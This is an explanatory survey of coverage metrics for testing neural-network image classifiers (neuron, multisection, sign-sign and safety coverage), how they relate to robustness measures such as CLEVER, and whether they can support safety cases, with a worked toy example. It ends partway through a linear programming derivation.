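# Coverage metrics as a measure of neural network robustness, and their use in comparing networks for safety arguments

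## The claim, and the ideas it rests on

Coverage metrics for neural networks measure the percentage of a network's internal behaviour that a set of tests has exercised. Software engineers have long used similar metrics for ordinary programs, such as the percentage of lines of code that run at least once during testing. In the late 2010s researchers applied the idea to neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and much of automated driving. A network's behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so it is hard to know when it has been tested enough. Some researchers also proposed that coverage could help to measure a network's robustness, meaning how well it keeps its answer when its input changes slightly, and that the results could support the case for using a network where mistakes injure people.

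In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) proposed four coverage criteria for neural networks, with four objectives: finding bugs, producing statistics about a network's safety, testing efficiently and analysing a network's internal structure. James Sharp, Matthew Hill and Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory then joined the work, which the Ministry of Defence partly sponsored. The larger group set more ambitious objectives in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019). The group wrote that coverage-guided testing has to find bugs, quantify a network's robustness and help analyse its internals. It should also let developers compare networks, and it should be able to support any argument about safety.

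The list, which opens with "We believe", states what a good testing method ought to achieve, and the experiments that follow take up some items more fully than others. Sun and colleagues generated tests, scored networks and compared a pair of them, but they did not argue that any particular system was safe. Their conclusion, more modest than the list, is that the metrics offer a way to obtain evidence of robustness, and they envisaged such evidence contributing to safety cases.

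### What a network computes, and what counts as a test

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into a list of scores, one for each possible label. The calculation runs through a series of layers in one direction, without loops. Each layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is simply a place where the network computes one number. It multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias:

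u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each neuron in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, then applies an activation function to its sum, u. The most popular is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces u with zero when u is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A neuron with a negative sum therefore contributes nothing to the next layer. The network's answer is the label with the highest score at the output. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the answers match a large set of labelled examples.

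Sun and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and zero biases. For the input (0, 1), the sums in the first hidden layer are 1, −2 and 1. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the layer outputs 1, 0 and 1. The sums in the second hidden layer are then 3, −2 and 8, and its outputs are 3, 0 and 8. For the input (0.1, 0.1), the second layer's sums are 1, 1.5 and −0.5, so its middle neuron has switched on and its last neuron has switched off. A ReLU network is a linear function of its input as long as the same neurons stay on. Changes in which neurons are on make it non-linear, and coverage metrics for neural networks mostly count events of this kind.

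A test suite is the finite set of inputs a tester runs the network on. The tester also needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether the network passed or failed on each input. The ideal oracle would compare the network's label with the true one, but people would have to supply the true labels, which costs too much for the huge number of inputs a program can generate. Sun and colleagues therefore use a proxy that starts from a set of correctly labelled inputs. A new input x′ passes if some labelled input x lies within a fixed distance b of it and the network gives both the same label.

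This rule checks whether the network is consistent around known examples, so it doesn't help with an input that resembles none of them. It also depends on b, which the tester must choose for each problem. If b is too large, the rule includes pairs of images that should have different labels. The oracle is separate from the coverage calculation, which measures how widely the tests range over the network's internal conditions and ignores expected outputs. In principle, a test suite could therefore reach 100% coverage while the network answered every test wrongly.

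### Code coverage, and why it fails on networks

The idea of measuring how complete a test suite is comes from ordinary software. The simplest measure is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. Running a statement once does not show that it is right, but a statement that no test has run is an obvious gap. Decision coverage is stricter. A decision is a point where the program chooses between two paths, and the tests must make each decision come out both true and false.

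Many decisions combine several conditions. An example that runs through the literature is

((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

A tester can satisfy decision coverage here with two tests. In the first, the three conditions are false, true and false (FTF), and the decision is false. In the second, they are true, false and true (TFT), and the decision is true. The pair also achieves condition coverage, because each condition takes both values. But all three conditions differ between the tests, so the tester cannot tell which one changed the decision. If the programmer had forgotten (b = 0) and written only (a > 3) and (c ≠ 4), both tests would still give the expected result, and the mistake would go unnoticed.

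Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this gap. It requires tests which show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the other conditions stay fixed. Four tests are enough for the example, out of eight possible combinations:

| Test | Sample values | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTF | a=1, b=0, c=4 | false | true | false | false |
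| FTT | a=1, b=0, c=5 | false | true | true | true |
| FFT | a=1, b=2, c=5 | false | false | true | false |
| TFT | a=5, b=2, c=5 | true | false | true | true |

FFT and TFT differ only in (a > 3), FFT and FTT only in (b = 0), and FTF and FTT only in (c ≠ 4). The decision changes within each pair. These tests would reveal that the programmer forgot (b = 0), because the faulty program returns false on FTT, where the correct answer is true. A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC often needs only n + 1 tests, which is much of its appeal. It is best known for its use in aviation. The NASA researcher Hayhurst explains in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* how to assess it for flight software under the strictest level of the regulatory guidance.

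None of this transfers directly to a neural network. The program that runs a trained network is a short loop that multiplies, adds, compares the sum with zero and moves on to the next neuron. Almost any image runs the whole loop, and usually produces both outcomes of the comparison, since some neurons will have positive sums and others negative ones. A single photograph can therefore bring statement and decision coverage close to 100%. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the network useless but barely change its coverage.

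Sun and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the network's flow of control, which is too simple to reflect what the network learned in training. What it learned is stored in the weights and shows up in the values that the neurons take on a given input. The natural remedy is to count neurons, or connected pairs of neurons, where a software tester would count statements and conditions. It is less clear whether the analogy holds. In the example above, the programmer intended a meaning for each condition, and the outcome can be checked against a specification. A single neuron generally has no intended meaning and no specification to check it against.

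### Adversarial examples

Coverage research looks mostly for one kind of failure, the adversarial example. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines this by starting with an input x that the network labels correctly. A changed input x̂ is an adversarial example if it is at most some small distance d from x and a human gives both the same label, but the network gives them different labels. In one of the survey's examples, a leading network took a green traffic light for a red one after a single pixel in the image was changed. In another, two misspelt words caused a classifier to change its label for a medical record from "positive" to "negative". As the misspellings show, an adversarial example does not require an adversary, and the name has stuck for historical reasons.

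Researchers usually define "close" using one of a family of distances called Lₚ norms. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any one pixel, the L₂ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L₀ counts how many pixels differ. Much of this research uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel in such an image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L₂ distance of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on both measures. The single-pixel change is therefore the larger of the two by L∞ but the smaller by L₂, so a claim that a network withstands "small" changes is incomplete without the norm and the limit.

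All these distances approximate human judgements of similarity imperfectly. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels hardly changes how it looks to a person, but it can produce a large distance by every one of these measures.

### Robustness

In its broadest sense robustness covers a great deal. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, quote draft international standards that define it as the degree to which an AI system can maintain its performance under any circumstances. Research on networks works with narrower definitions that a computer can check. The commonest is local robustness, which concerns one input at a time. A network F is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if

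‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ implies F(x′) = F(x), for every x′

Here F(x) is the label the network assigns to x, so the condition means that every input within δ of x gets the same label as x. A natural score for x is the largest distance the network can tolerate there, which Wang and colleagues write as ρ(F, x) and define as the smallest δ at which local robustness fails. An adversarial example at distance 0.05 proves that ρ is at most 0.05. A search that finds no adversarial example doesn't prove that ρ is larger, because the search may have missed one. Only a mathematical proof can show that the network is robust out to a given distance. Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial testing, which gives upper bounds on robustness, from formal verification, which gives lower bounds. Coverage-guided testing, like other testing, can't give a lower bound.

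Nor does local robustness imply that the answers are right. A network that labels every image "3" is perfectly robust at every distance.

Statements about a whole network call for global robustness, and here Wang and colleagues find no agreed definition. The obvious idea, local robustness at every possible input, cannot work. Imagine blending an image of a 3 gradually into an image of an 8. Somewhere along the way the label has to flip, and on either side of that point two almost identical images get different labels. Any network that uses more than one label has such boundaries. One way round the problem is to look at the output scores, which change gradually, and to require that

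‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ implies |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ ε, for every x and x′

where F now stands for a score and ε is the largest change in it that the user will accept. Leino and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, instead allow the network to decline to answer near a boundary, so that no two inputs within δ of each other receive conflicting labels. A third approach measures local robustness at many test inputs and reports a summary such as the average. The summary is the most practical of these, but it describes the network only on inputs like those in the sample.

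A German standard that Wang and colleagues discuss also separates robustness by what causes the input to change. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberately crafted inputs, and the standard treats it as a security concern. Corruption robustness concerns natural disturbances such as noise, faulty equipment or a shift in the kind of data that arrives, and the standard treats it as a safety concern. The distinction matters for the coverage proposal because every approach to testing networks in the survey by Huang and colleagues relates to local robustness, usually within a small Lₚ distance of a known image. Rain, glare and dirt will more often change the images from a car's camera, and good behaviour within a small Lₚ distance is weak evidence of good behaviour under those conditions.

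To check whether coverage has anything to do with robustness, researchers need a measure of robustness that does not itself come from coverage. One ingredient of such measures is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a function's output changes as its input moves. For a function f on a region of inputs η, it is the largest value, over all pairs of different points x₁ and x₂ in η, of

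|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

A small constant means that outputs cannot change quickly. Suppose that on some image the correct label scores 9 and the runner-up 7, a gap of 2. If the gap cannot shrink faster than 10 units per unit of distance anywhere nearby, an attacker must move the image by at least 2/10 = 0.2 before the runner-up can overtake. This holds if the constant is a true upper limit throughout the region. The exact constant is hard to compute for a large network, and an upper limit that is easy to compute can be so high that the guaranteed distance is almost zero.

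The CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the exact constant with a statistical estimate. For a given input, the method draws many random points from a small region around it and measures how steeply the gap between the correct label and a rival changes at each one. It keeps the steepest value from each batch of points. It then fits these values with a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, and takes the upper end of the curve as the estimated Lipschitz constant. Dividing the gap at the input by that constant estimates the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. The score is the lowest such estimate over all rival labels, capped at the radius of the sampled region, so a higher score indicates a more robust network at that input. Huang and colleagues class CLEVER among methods with statistical rather than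 deterministic guarantees. If the sampling misses a steep spot, the score comes out too high. It is still useful as an independent measure of robustness because it doesn't depend on which neurons a test suite has activated.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It consists of a claim, evidence in the form of test results, analyses and records, and an argument for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Engineers also use the wider term "assurance case", which can cover properties other than safety.

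A safety argument for a delivery vehicle might claim that, on a certain set of roads in daylight, its network misreads a speed-limit sign less than once in a given number of kilometres. The evidence might include 10,000 test images and a coverage figure of 95%. The coverage figure alone establishes nothing about misread signs. Someone also has to argue that the tests represent those roads, that the oracle would have caught a misreading, and that covering 95% of the chosen internal conditions makes an undetected failure less likely.

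Huang and colleagues explain that they rely on testing because mathematical verification, though it gives guarantees, takes so much computation that it is hard to apply to networks of industrial size. Testing can handle larger networks but gives no guarantee, so its results contribute to an assurance case instead. They offer the intuition that high coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, and so the network has a lower chance of containing undetected bugs. This reasoning would fail if the network's dangerous mistakes had little to do with the internal conditions that the coverage criterion counts, and only experiments can settle whether they do.

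Between a coverage figure and a claim about safety there are therefore several steps, each open to a separate challenge:

1. What does the coverage percentage count, and how difficult is it to reach a high value?
2. How do researchers turn coverage, together with the share of tests that prove adversarial, into a statement about robustness?
3. Does coverage rise and fall with robustness when someone measures the two independently?
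4. Do tests chosen to increase coverage find more failures than tests chosen in other ways?
5. When two networks go through the same procedure, do the better figures belong to the network that is safer to use?
6. What purpose does coverage serve in established safety standards, and does that purpose carry over to networks?
7. Which claims in a safety case can a coverage figure support, and what other evidence do those claims need?

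## How the coverage of a network is defined and calculated

A coverage percentage is the share of the internal conditions listed by a criterion that at least one test triggers. Depending on the criterion, the list can cover single neurons, ranges of a neuron's output, pairs of connected neurons, or patterns across the whole network. The toy network of Sun and colleagues is small enough to work through most of these criteria by hand.

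Call the neurons in the first hidden layer A1, A2 and A3, and those in the second B1, B2 and B3. For an input (x₁, x₂) the sums are

A1 = 4x₁ + x₂,  A2 = −2x₂,  A3 = −x₁ + x₂

B1 = 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃,  B2 = 3a₁ + 6a₂ − 5a₃,  B3 = −a₁ + 4a₂ + 9a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the outputs of A1, A2 and A3 after ReLU. Take a test suite of two inputs, (0.1, 0) and (0, −1):

| Neuron | Sum on (0.1, 0) | Output | Sum on (0, −1) | Output | Does it switch? |
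|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 | 0 | yes, on to off |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | no, on both times |
| A3 | −0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | no, off both times |
| B1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −14 | 0 | yes, on to off |
| B2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 12 | 12 | no, on both times |
| B3 | −0.4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | yes, off to on |

Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as on, or active, whenever ReLU leaves its sum unchanged. A sum of exactly 0 therefore counts as on, which determines the entry for A2.

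### Counting single neurons

Neuron coverage, the oldest of these criteria, is

(hidden neurons that at least one test activates) / (all hidden neurons)

The two tests activate every neuron except A3, so neuron coverage is 5/6, or 83%.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart to code coverage. In most of the systems they tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They count a neuron as active when its output exceeds a threshold chosen by the tester, so a neuron coverage figure means very little without its threshold. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, built DNNCov, a tool that computes many coverage metrics at once. They ran the 10,000 standard MNIST test images through LeNet-1, a small network for reading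 digits. Neuron coverage was 100% with a threshold of 0, 62% with 0.2, 31% with 0.5 and 24% with 0.75.

Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with a simplified network that sorts images into cars and faces. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. A photograph of a clown would activate both strongly, and the network might then label the clown a car. Random testing would probably miss this mistake because red noses are rare. But neuron coverage would probably miss it too. An ordinary face activates the first neuron and a red car the second, which is enough to cover both without any test that activates them together.

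### Counting ranges of output

Describing a neuron as on or off is also crude, because its output can take any value above zero. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed several finer criteria. The method first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest outputs. The paper calls the range between these values the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region.

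*k-multisection neuron coverage* divides the range from low to high into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

(sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose a neuron's outputs in training ranged from 0 to 2, and this range is divided into k = 4 equal sections. Three tests with outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 1.7 reach only the first and last sections, so the neuron's coverage is 2/4. Each test reaches at most one section per neuron, so 500 tests cannot give coverage above 50% when k is 1,000.

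*Neuron boundary coverage* is based on outputs outside the range. Each neuron has two conditions, an output above high and an output below low, and coverage is the share of all these conditions that the tests meet. *Strong neuron activation coverage* uses only the upper condition. The lower one is often impossible to meet in a ReLU network, because a neuron that was off for even one training image has a low of 0 and its output cannot be negative. For LeNet-5, a larger relative of LeNet-1, Usman and colleagues report 1.16% strong activation coverage and 0.58% boundary coverage. Boundary coverage is exactly half, as it would be if no neuron's output had fallen below its low in any test.

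*Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. Increasing k therefore cannot lower the score. Yet DNNCov gives LeNet-1 a score of 89% for k = 10 and 1% for k = 1,000, so the tool must be computing something other than the stated definition, and its top-k figures need to be interpreted with caution.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different calculations. Huang and colleagues count a neuron towards multisection coverage only when the tests have reached all of its sections, so a neuron with nine of its ten sections reached scores 0%, whereas Ma and colleagues would score it 90%. Sun and colleagues, for simplicity, use only the upper bound in their boundary coverage, which makes it the same as strong activation coverage.

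### Counting pairs of neurons

All the criteria so far are calculated from individual neurons, without considering the connections between them. MC/DC, the avionics criterion, requires evidence that each condition affects the decision by itself. Sun and colleagues adapt this requirement to networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions. Each item on the list is now a pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and the tester covers it by comparing two tests.

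A neuron can change in two ways between two tests. In a sign change, it switches on or off. In a value change, its sum changes by an amount the tester considers significant, for example by a factor of at least d. Applying these two types of change to a pair of neurons gives four criteria, all of which require that no other neuron in the first neuron's layer switches on or off.

| Criterion | First neuron | Second neuron | Example in the toy network |
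|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | switches | switches | (0.1, 0) and (0, −1): A1 switches off, B3 switches on |
| Value-sign (VS) | changes in value without switching | switches | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1): A1 falls from 1 to 0.5, B3 switches off |
| Sign-value (SV) | switches | changes in value without switching | (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1): A1 switches on, B2 falls from 12 to 2.1 |
| Value-value (VV) | changes in value without switching | changes in value without switching | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5): A1 falls from 1 to 0.9, B3 falls from 8 to 2.7 |

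If O is the set of neuron pairs, T the test suite and f one of the four criteria, the coverage metric is

M_f = |{α ∈ O : some x₁, x₂ ∈ T satisfy f for α}| / |O|

There are nine neuron pairs between the toy network's hidden layers. When the input changes from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1), A1 is the only neuron in its layer that switches, and B1 and B3 switch in the next layer. The two tests therefore cover the pairs (A1, B1) and (A1, B3), which gives a sign-sign coverage of 2/9, or 22%. The same tests gave 83% neuron coverage.

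This result depends on counting a sum of 0 as on. If only sums above 0 counted as on, A2 would have been off in the first test and on in the second. Two neurons in the first layer would then have switched, so sign-sign coverage would be 0/9, while neuron coverage would remain 5/6. Exact zeros should be rarer in a trained network with nonzero biases, but the example shows how easily the condition on the rest of the layer can fail.

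The example also shows a gap between sign-sign coverage and MC/DC. Sun and colleagues describe their criteria as capturing causal relationships in the network, and sign-sign coverage as evidence that the first neuron independently affects the second. In MC/DC, the other conditions keep their truth values, so nothing about them changes. Sign-sign coverage only requires the other neurons to stay on or off, and their outputs can still change a great deal. In the pair (A1, B1), which the tests cover, B1's sum fell from 0.8 to −14. The loss of A1's output accounts for only 0.8 of that fall, and by itself would have left the sum at 0, which still counts as on. The other 14 came from A2, whose output rose from 0 to 2 and reached B1 with a weight of −7. A2 switched B1 off, but the criterion attributes the switch to A1 because A1 is the neuron that changed sign. It's safer to read sign-sign coverage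 as evidence only that the two neurons switched together.

The other three criteria depend on the value function, the rule for which changes are significant. For their MNIST networks, Sun and colleagues required the second neuron's sum to grow by a factor of at least 2 for sign-value coverage and at least 5 for value-value coverage, and they call these choices empirical. The sums 8 and 2.7 in the table differ by a factor of about 3, so the change would be too small for their value-value criterion, whichever test input came first. The ratio also uses the sum before ReLU. In the sign-value example, B1's sum moves from −14 to −0.8, which is a large change by this measure, but B1 outputs 0 both times, so the change doesn't affect the next layer.

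The value function for the first neuron was left unspecified to speed up the experiments. This weakens value-sign and value-value coverage considerably. Without that function, none of the remaining conditions depends on which first-layer neuron is in the pair, so the measure still counts pairs but in effect tests only the second neuron. For example, if B3 switches between two tests while no first-layer neuron does, those tests cover (A1, B3), (A2, B3) and (A3, B3) at once.

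Sun and colleagues state their definitions in terms of "features", which are sets of one or more neurons. A feature changes sign only if every neuron in it changes sign. They resort to larger features in very large networks.

### Whole patterns, and distance from the training data

The strictest criterion takes the whole network at once. An activation pattern records which hidden neurons are on and which are off. *Safety coverage*, as Sun and colleagues formalise earlier work, groups together all inputs that produce the same pattern and asks for a test in each group:

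(patterns that at least one test produces) / (patterns that can occur)

Six neurons have 2⁶ = 64 conceivable patterns, but the toy network's weights make most of them impossible. Its equations allow only thirteen. Twelve of these occupy whole regions of the input plane, and the other occurs only at (0, 0), where every sum is zero. The two tests produce two of the thirteen patterns, so safety coverage is 15%.

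Some criteria do not use a list of neurons or patterns. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Kim and colleagues, who argue that a good test suite should contain inputs ranging from very similar to the training data to very different from it. Their *surprise adequacy* measures how unusual each test is by comparing the neurons' outputs on it with their outputs on the training data. One version measures the distance between the two, and another estimates how likely the test's outputs are, given the training data. *Surprise coverage* then divides the range of surprise values into equal buckets and reports the share that contain at least one test. With ten buckets, a suite of tests that all resemble the training images might fill two and score 20%. If the upper buckets were empty, the tester would look for more unusual inputs, although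 an input can be unusual because it is a hard case or because it is meaningless noise.

Guo and colleagues found 89 papers on coverage-guided testing published up to April 2025, and the number of criteria has grown with the number of papers. Later criteria include NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which summarises how the outputs in a layer vary together. Others ignore the network's internals and count the operating conditions that the tests represent, such as weather and road type.

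### Weaker and stronger criteria

With so many criteria it helps to know which ones demand more. Sun and colleagues call a criterion M₁ weaker than M₂, written M₁ ⪯ M₂, if for every test suite

M₁ < 100% implies M₂ < 100%

Put the other way round, a suite with full coverage under M₂ must also have full coverage under M₁. Decision coverage is weaker than MC/DC in this sense. For networks they obtain

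neuron coverage ⪯ sign-sign coverage ⪯ safety coverage

The first relation holds because a neuron that no test activates never switches between two tests. Sign-sign coverage of any pair containing that neuron requires such a switch, so none of its pairs are covered and sign-sign coverage is below 100%. In the toy network, A3 is such a neuron, and its pairs with B1, B2 and B3 are all uncovered.

Full neuron coverage does not guarantee high sign-sign coverage. The input (0.1, 0.5) activates every neuron except A2, and (0, −1) activates A2, so these two tests reach 100% neuron coverage. But all three neurons in the first layer switch on or off from one input to the other, so sign-sign coverage is 0%.

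Sun and colleagues also treat the DeepGauge criteria as special cases of their own, provided the tester picks a suitable value function. For instance, sign-value coverage includes boundary coverage if a value change is defined as the second neuron's output exceeding its training maximum.

The ordering of criteria by strength compares test suites only at 100% coverage, which is reportedly rarely achievable for pairs. A developer can't use it to judge whether 60% sign-sign coverage is more thorough than 95% multisection coverage. It also doesn't establish whether the additional tests required by a stronger criterion find more failures.

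### The cost at each end

One of the MNIST networks that Sun and colleagues trained has hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons. The length of the list for each criterion follows from these numbers:

| Criterion | Conditions to cover |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 378 |
| 10-multisection coverage | 3,780 |
| Sign-sign coverage, between hidden layers | 22,852 |
| Safety coverage | up to 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits |

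A few tests can be enough to reach full neuron coverage. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon (2019) reached 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1 with two inputs, then found many more inputs that the network handled wrongly. Once a metric reaches its maximum, it can't guide the search for further tests or distinguish a small test suite from a large one. Some networks take more inputs to saturate. Ten random inputs averaged only 31% neuron coverage across LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, but 550 inputs generated to raise coverage brought the average to 98.5%.

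Sekhon's remedy was to count triples of neurons, two in one layer and one in the next, and to require tests that produce every on-off combination of each pair within a triple. This would require a test that activates the "nose" and "red" neurons together, which neither neuron coverage nor sign-sign coverage requires. A similar set of 550 generated inputs covered 31% of the triples. LeNet-5 has 651,720 such triples.

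Full safety coverage is out of reach for any network of useful size. Sun and colleagues note that achieving it is NP-hard, meaning that with every known method, computing time explodes as networks grow. Even full coverage would not prove that the network is right. The output scores are linear within each region of inputs that share an activation pattern, but two linear functions can cross, so the label can change inside a region where the only test gave the correct answer.

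Sun and colleagues present their criteria as a compromise between the two extremes. The number of neuron pairs to cover grows with the product of neighbouring layers' sizes, which is manageable for small networks. To shorten the list, they tried keeping only each neuron's ten incoming connections with the largest weights, which they reasoned have the most influence, and the resulting coverage was close to the figure for all pairs. Checking an existing test suite is also laborious, because any two tests may together cover a neuron pair, and 10,000 tests make almost 50 million pairs of tests.

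The DNNCov results show how much the coverage achieved by the same tests varies between criteria. Usman and colleagues ran the standard test sets through several networks, including ResNet20, which classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway.

| Metric | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
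| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 24% | 67% | 14% | 53% |
| 10-multisection | 95% | 91% | 99% | 62% |
| 1,000-multisection | 60% | 59% | 71% | 44% |
| Strong activation | 0.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| Sign-sign | 6% | 11% | 25% | 28% |
| Value-value | 100% | 15% | 99.6% | 47% |

The ranking of the networks changes from row to row. TinyTaxiNet has the lowest neuron coverage at threshold 0 and the highest sign-sign coverage. On LeNet-5, neuron coverage reached its final value with a tenth of the test images, while multisection and boundary coverage kept rising as Usman and colleagues added more. They take this as a sign that multisection and boundary coverage better indicate the quality of a test set, but it could also mean only that those metrics respond to the number of tests.

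### What coverage responds to

A useful coverage metric should rise when a test suite exercises more of the network's functions. Sun and colleagues tested this on ten MNIST networks by treating each digit as one function. They measured coverage with validation images of the digit 0 only, then of 0 and 1, and so on up to all ten digits. If the labels represent functions fairly and are about equally complex, a good metric should rise in proportion to the number of digits.

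Neuron coverage and multisection coverage with two sections were already above 90% in every network when the test suite contained only images of 0, so a suite missing nine of the ten digits looked nearly complete by both measures. Sign-sign coverage rose roughly in a straight line as digits were added, at a rate that varied between networks, and ended at around 30% at most. Sun and colleagues conclude that their criteria can quantify how many test inputs are meaningfully different.

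The result against neuron coverage is convincing, because a metric that is nearly full after one digit can hardly rise when the other nine are added. The support for sign-sign coverage is harder to interpret. The validation set has 10,000 images, about 1,000 per digit, so each step added images as well as variety. Since the metric compares tests two at a time, going from 1,000 images to 10,000 multiplies the possible comparisons by about 100. Coverage might have risen just as steadily with 10,000 different images of the digit 0, but the experiment doesn't include that control.

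As a control, Usman and colleagues built test sets of exactly 800 MNIST images from one, two, three, five, seven or ten randomly chosen digits, and measured 14 configurations of the metrics on each set. Eleven were highest on the set with all ten digits. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 was 100% on every set, as in the earlier experiment, while sign-sign and sign-value coverage were 0% on every set. They conclude that many structural metrics are insensitive to functional diversity, which is harsher than this experiment supports, since most of the metrics moved in the right direction. The network's accuracy, by comparison, stayed between 95.9% and 97.5% and did not indicate which sets were more varied.

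The published summary divides each metric's change by that metric's own range, so it doesn't show how far the metric moved in absolute terms. A rise from 99% to 100% looks the same as one from 10% to 90%.

Among the MC/DC-style criteria, value-sign and value-value coverage rose with the number of digits, but the two criteria that require the first neuron to switch stayed at 0%. A score of 0% everywhere is no more informative than 100% everywhere, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the straight line that Sun and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues also used pairs of single neurons in fully connected networks, whereas Usman and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by using pairs of feature maps, the groups of neurons that apply one filter across an image. Under the 2019 definition, every neuron in a group has to switch at once while none outside it does, which will seldom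 happen. Using feature maps also makes the list of pairs very short. The four MC/DC-style percentages for LeNet-1 correspond to 3, 12, 33 and 52 pairs out of 52. A fair test of the original claim would combine the fixed set size with pairs of single neurons.

Usman and colleagues then tested whether coverage rises when a suite contains inputs that expose defects. In one experiment, they replaced up to 10% of 1,000 clean images with adversarial ones, made by changing pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage rose under ten of the 14 configurations, including sign-sign coverage, but stayed about the same under value-value coverage and three of the four versions of neuron coverage. In the other experiment, they used a network in which they had planted a backdoor during training, so that a small white square in the corner of any image made it answer "7". When up to 10% of the images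 contained the square, coverage rose under only five configurations, all from the DeepGauge family, and fell under four. It did not rise under any version of neuron coverage or of the MC/DC-style criteria.

Accuracy dropped by roughly nine percentage points in both experiments, so the defects were about equally serious. The difference in coverage suggests that the metrics respond to how unusual an input's neuron activations are, whether or not the network's answer is wrong. An adversarial change of this size alters the whole image and drives neurons beyond the values they took in training. A white square in one corner causes much less disturbance, and this network had been trained on images containing it.

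## How coverage is turned into a statement about robustness

Coverage takes no account of whether the network's answers are right, so Sun and colleagues do not read robustness from it alone. They pair the coverage M with an adversarial rate, AE:

AE = (test pairs that are adversarial examples) / (all test pairs in the suite)

As a general guide, a network with high M and low AE counts as robust. There are no thresholds for "high" and "low", and no formula for combining the two numbers into one score.

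Neither coverage (M) nor the adversarial rate (AE) is much use alone, because a network with high M can still be fragile to any degree, and a low AE is easy to obtain. A tester could copy each image, change one pixel by a thousandth and find an adversarial rate near 0% for almost any network, because almost nothing inside the network would have changed. Measuring coverage is meant to rule out tests this easy. If the tests have switched most of the neuron pairs and the label has hardly ever changed, the low rate is more likely to reflect the network itself. A high AE needs less support from M, because every adversarial example is a failure that the tester can reproduce.

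### From a neuron pair to a percentage

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a criterion, such as sign-sign coverage, and a pair of neurons that the suite has not yet covered.
2. Take a correctly labelled image x and generate a new input x′ so that the two together satisfy the criterion for that pair.
3. Apply the oracle. The two inputs form an adversarial example if they are close, meaning ‖x − x′‖ ≤ b, and the network gives them different labels.
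4. Repeat for the remaining neuron pairs, then calculate M from the pairs covered and AE from the tests that failed.

Step 2 takes the most work because random inputs seldom satisfy such a specific condition. Sun and colleagues use an exact but slow generator and a quick but unreliable one.

### Linear programming with a fixed activation pattern

Linear programming finds the values that minimise a quantity subject to a set of linear equations and inequalities. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, built a test generator that uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay on. "Concolic" joins "concrete" and "symbolic" because the method runs the network on an actual input, records which neurons are on, and writes that pattern as linear constraints.

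To cover a sign-sign pair, the generator reverses the constraints on the two target neurons. It keeps the pattern of every earlier layer and of the other neurons in the first target's layer. It leaves out the later layers, which cannot affect the pair. A solver then finds the input closest to x that satisfies all the constraints.

The toy network shows how this works. On the input (0.1, 0), A1 and B1 are both on. To cover the pair (A1, B1), the new input (x₁, x₂) must meet four conditions:

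- A1 is off: 4x₁ + x₂ < 0
- A2 stays on: −2x₂ ≥ 0
- A3 stays off: −x₁ + x₂ < 0
- B1 is off: 14x₂ < 0, since only A2 now contributes to its sum

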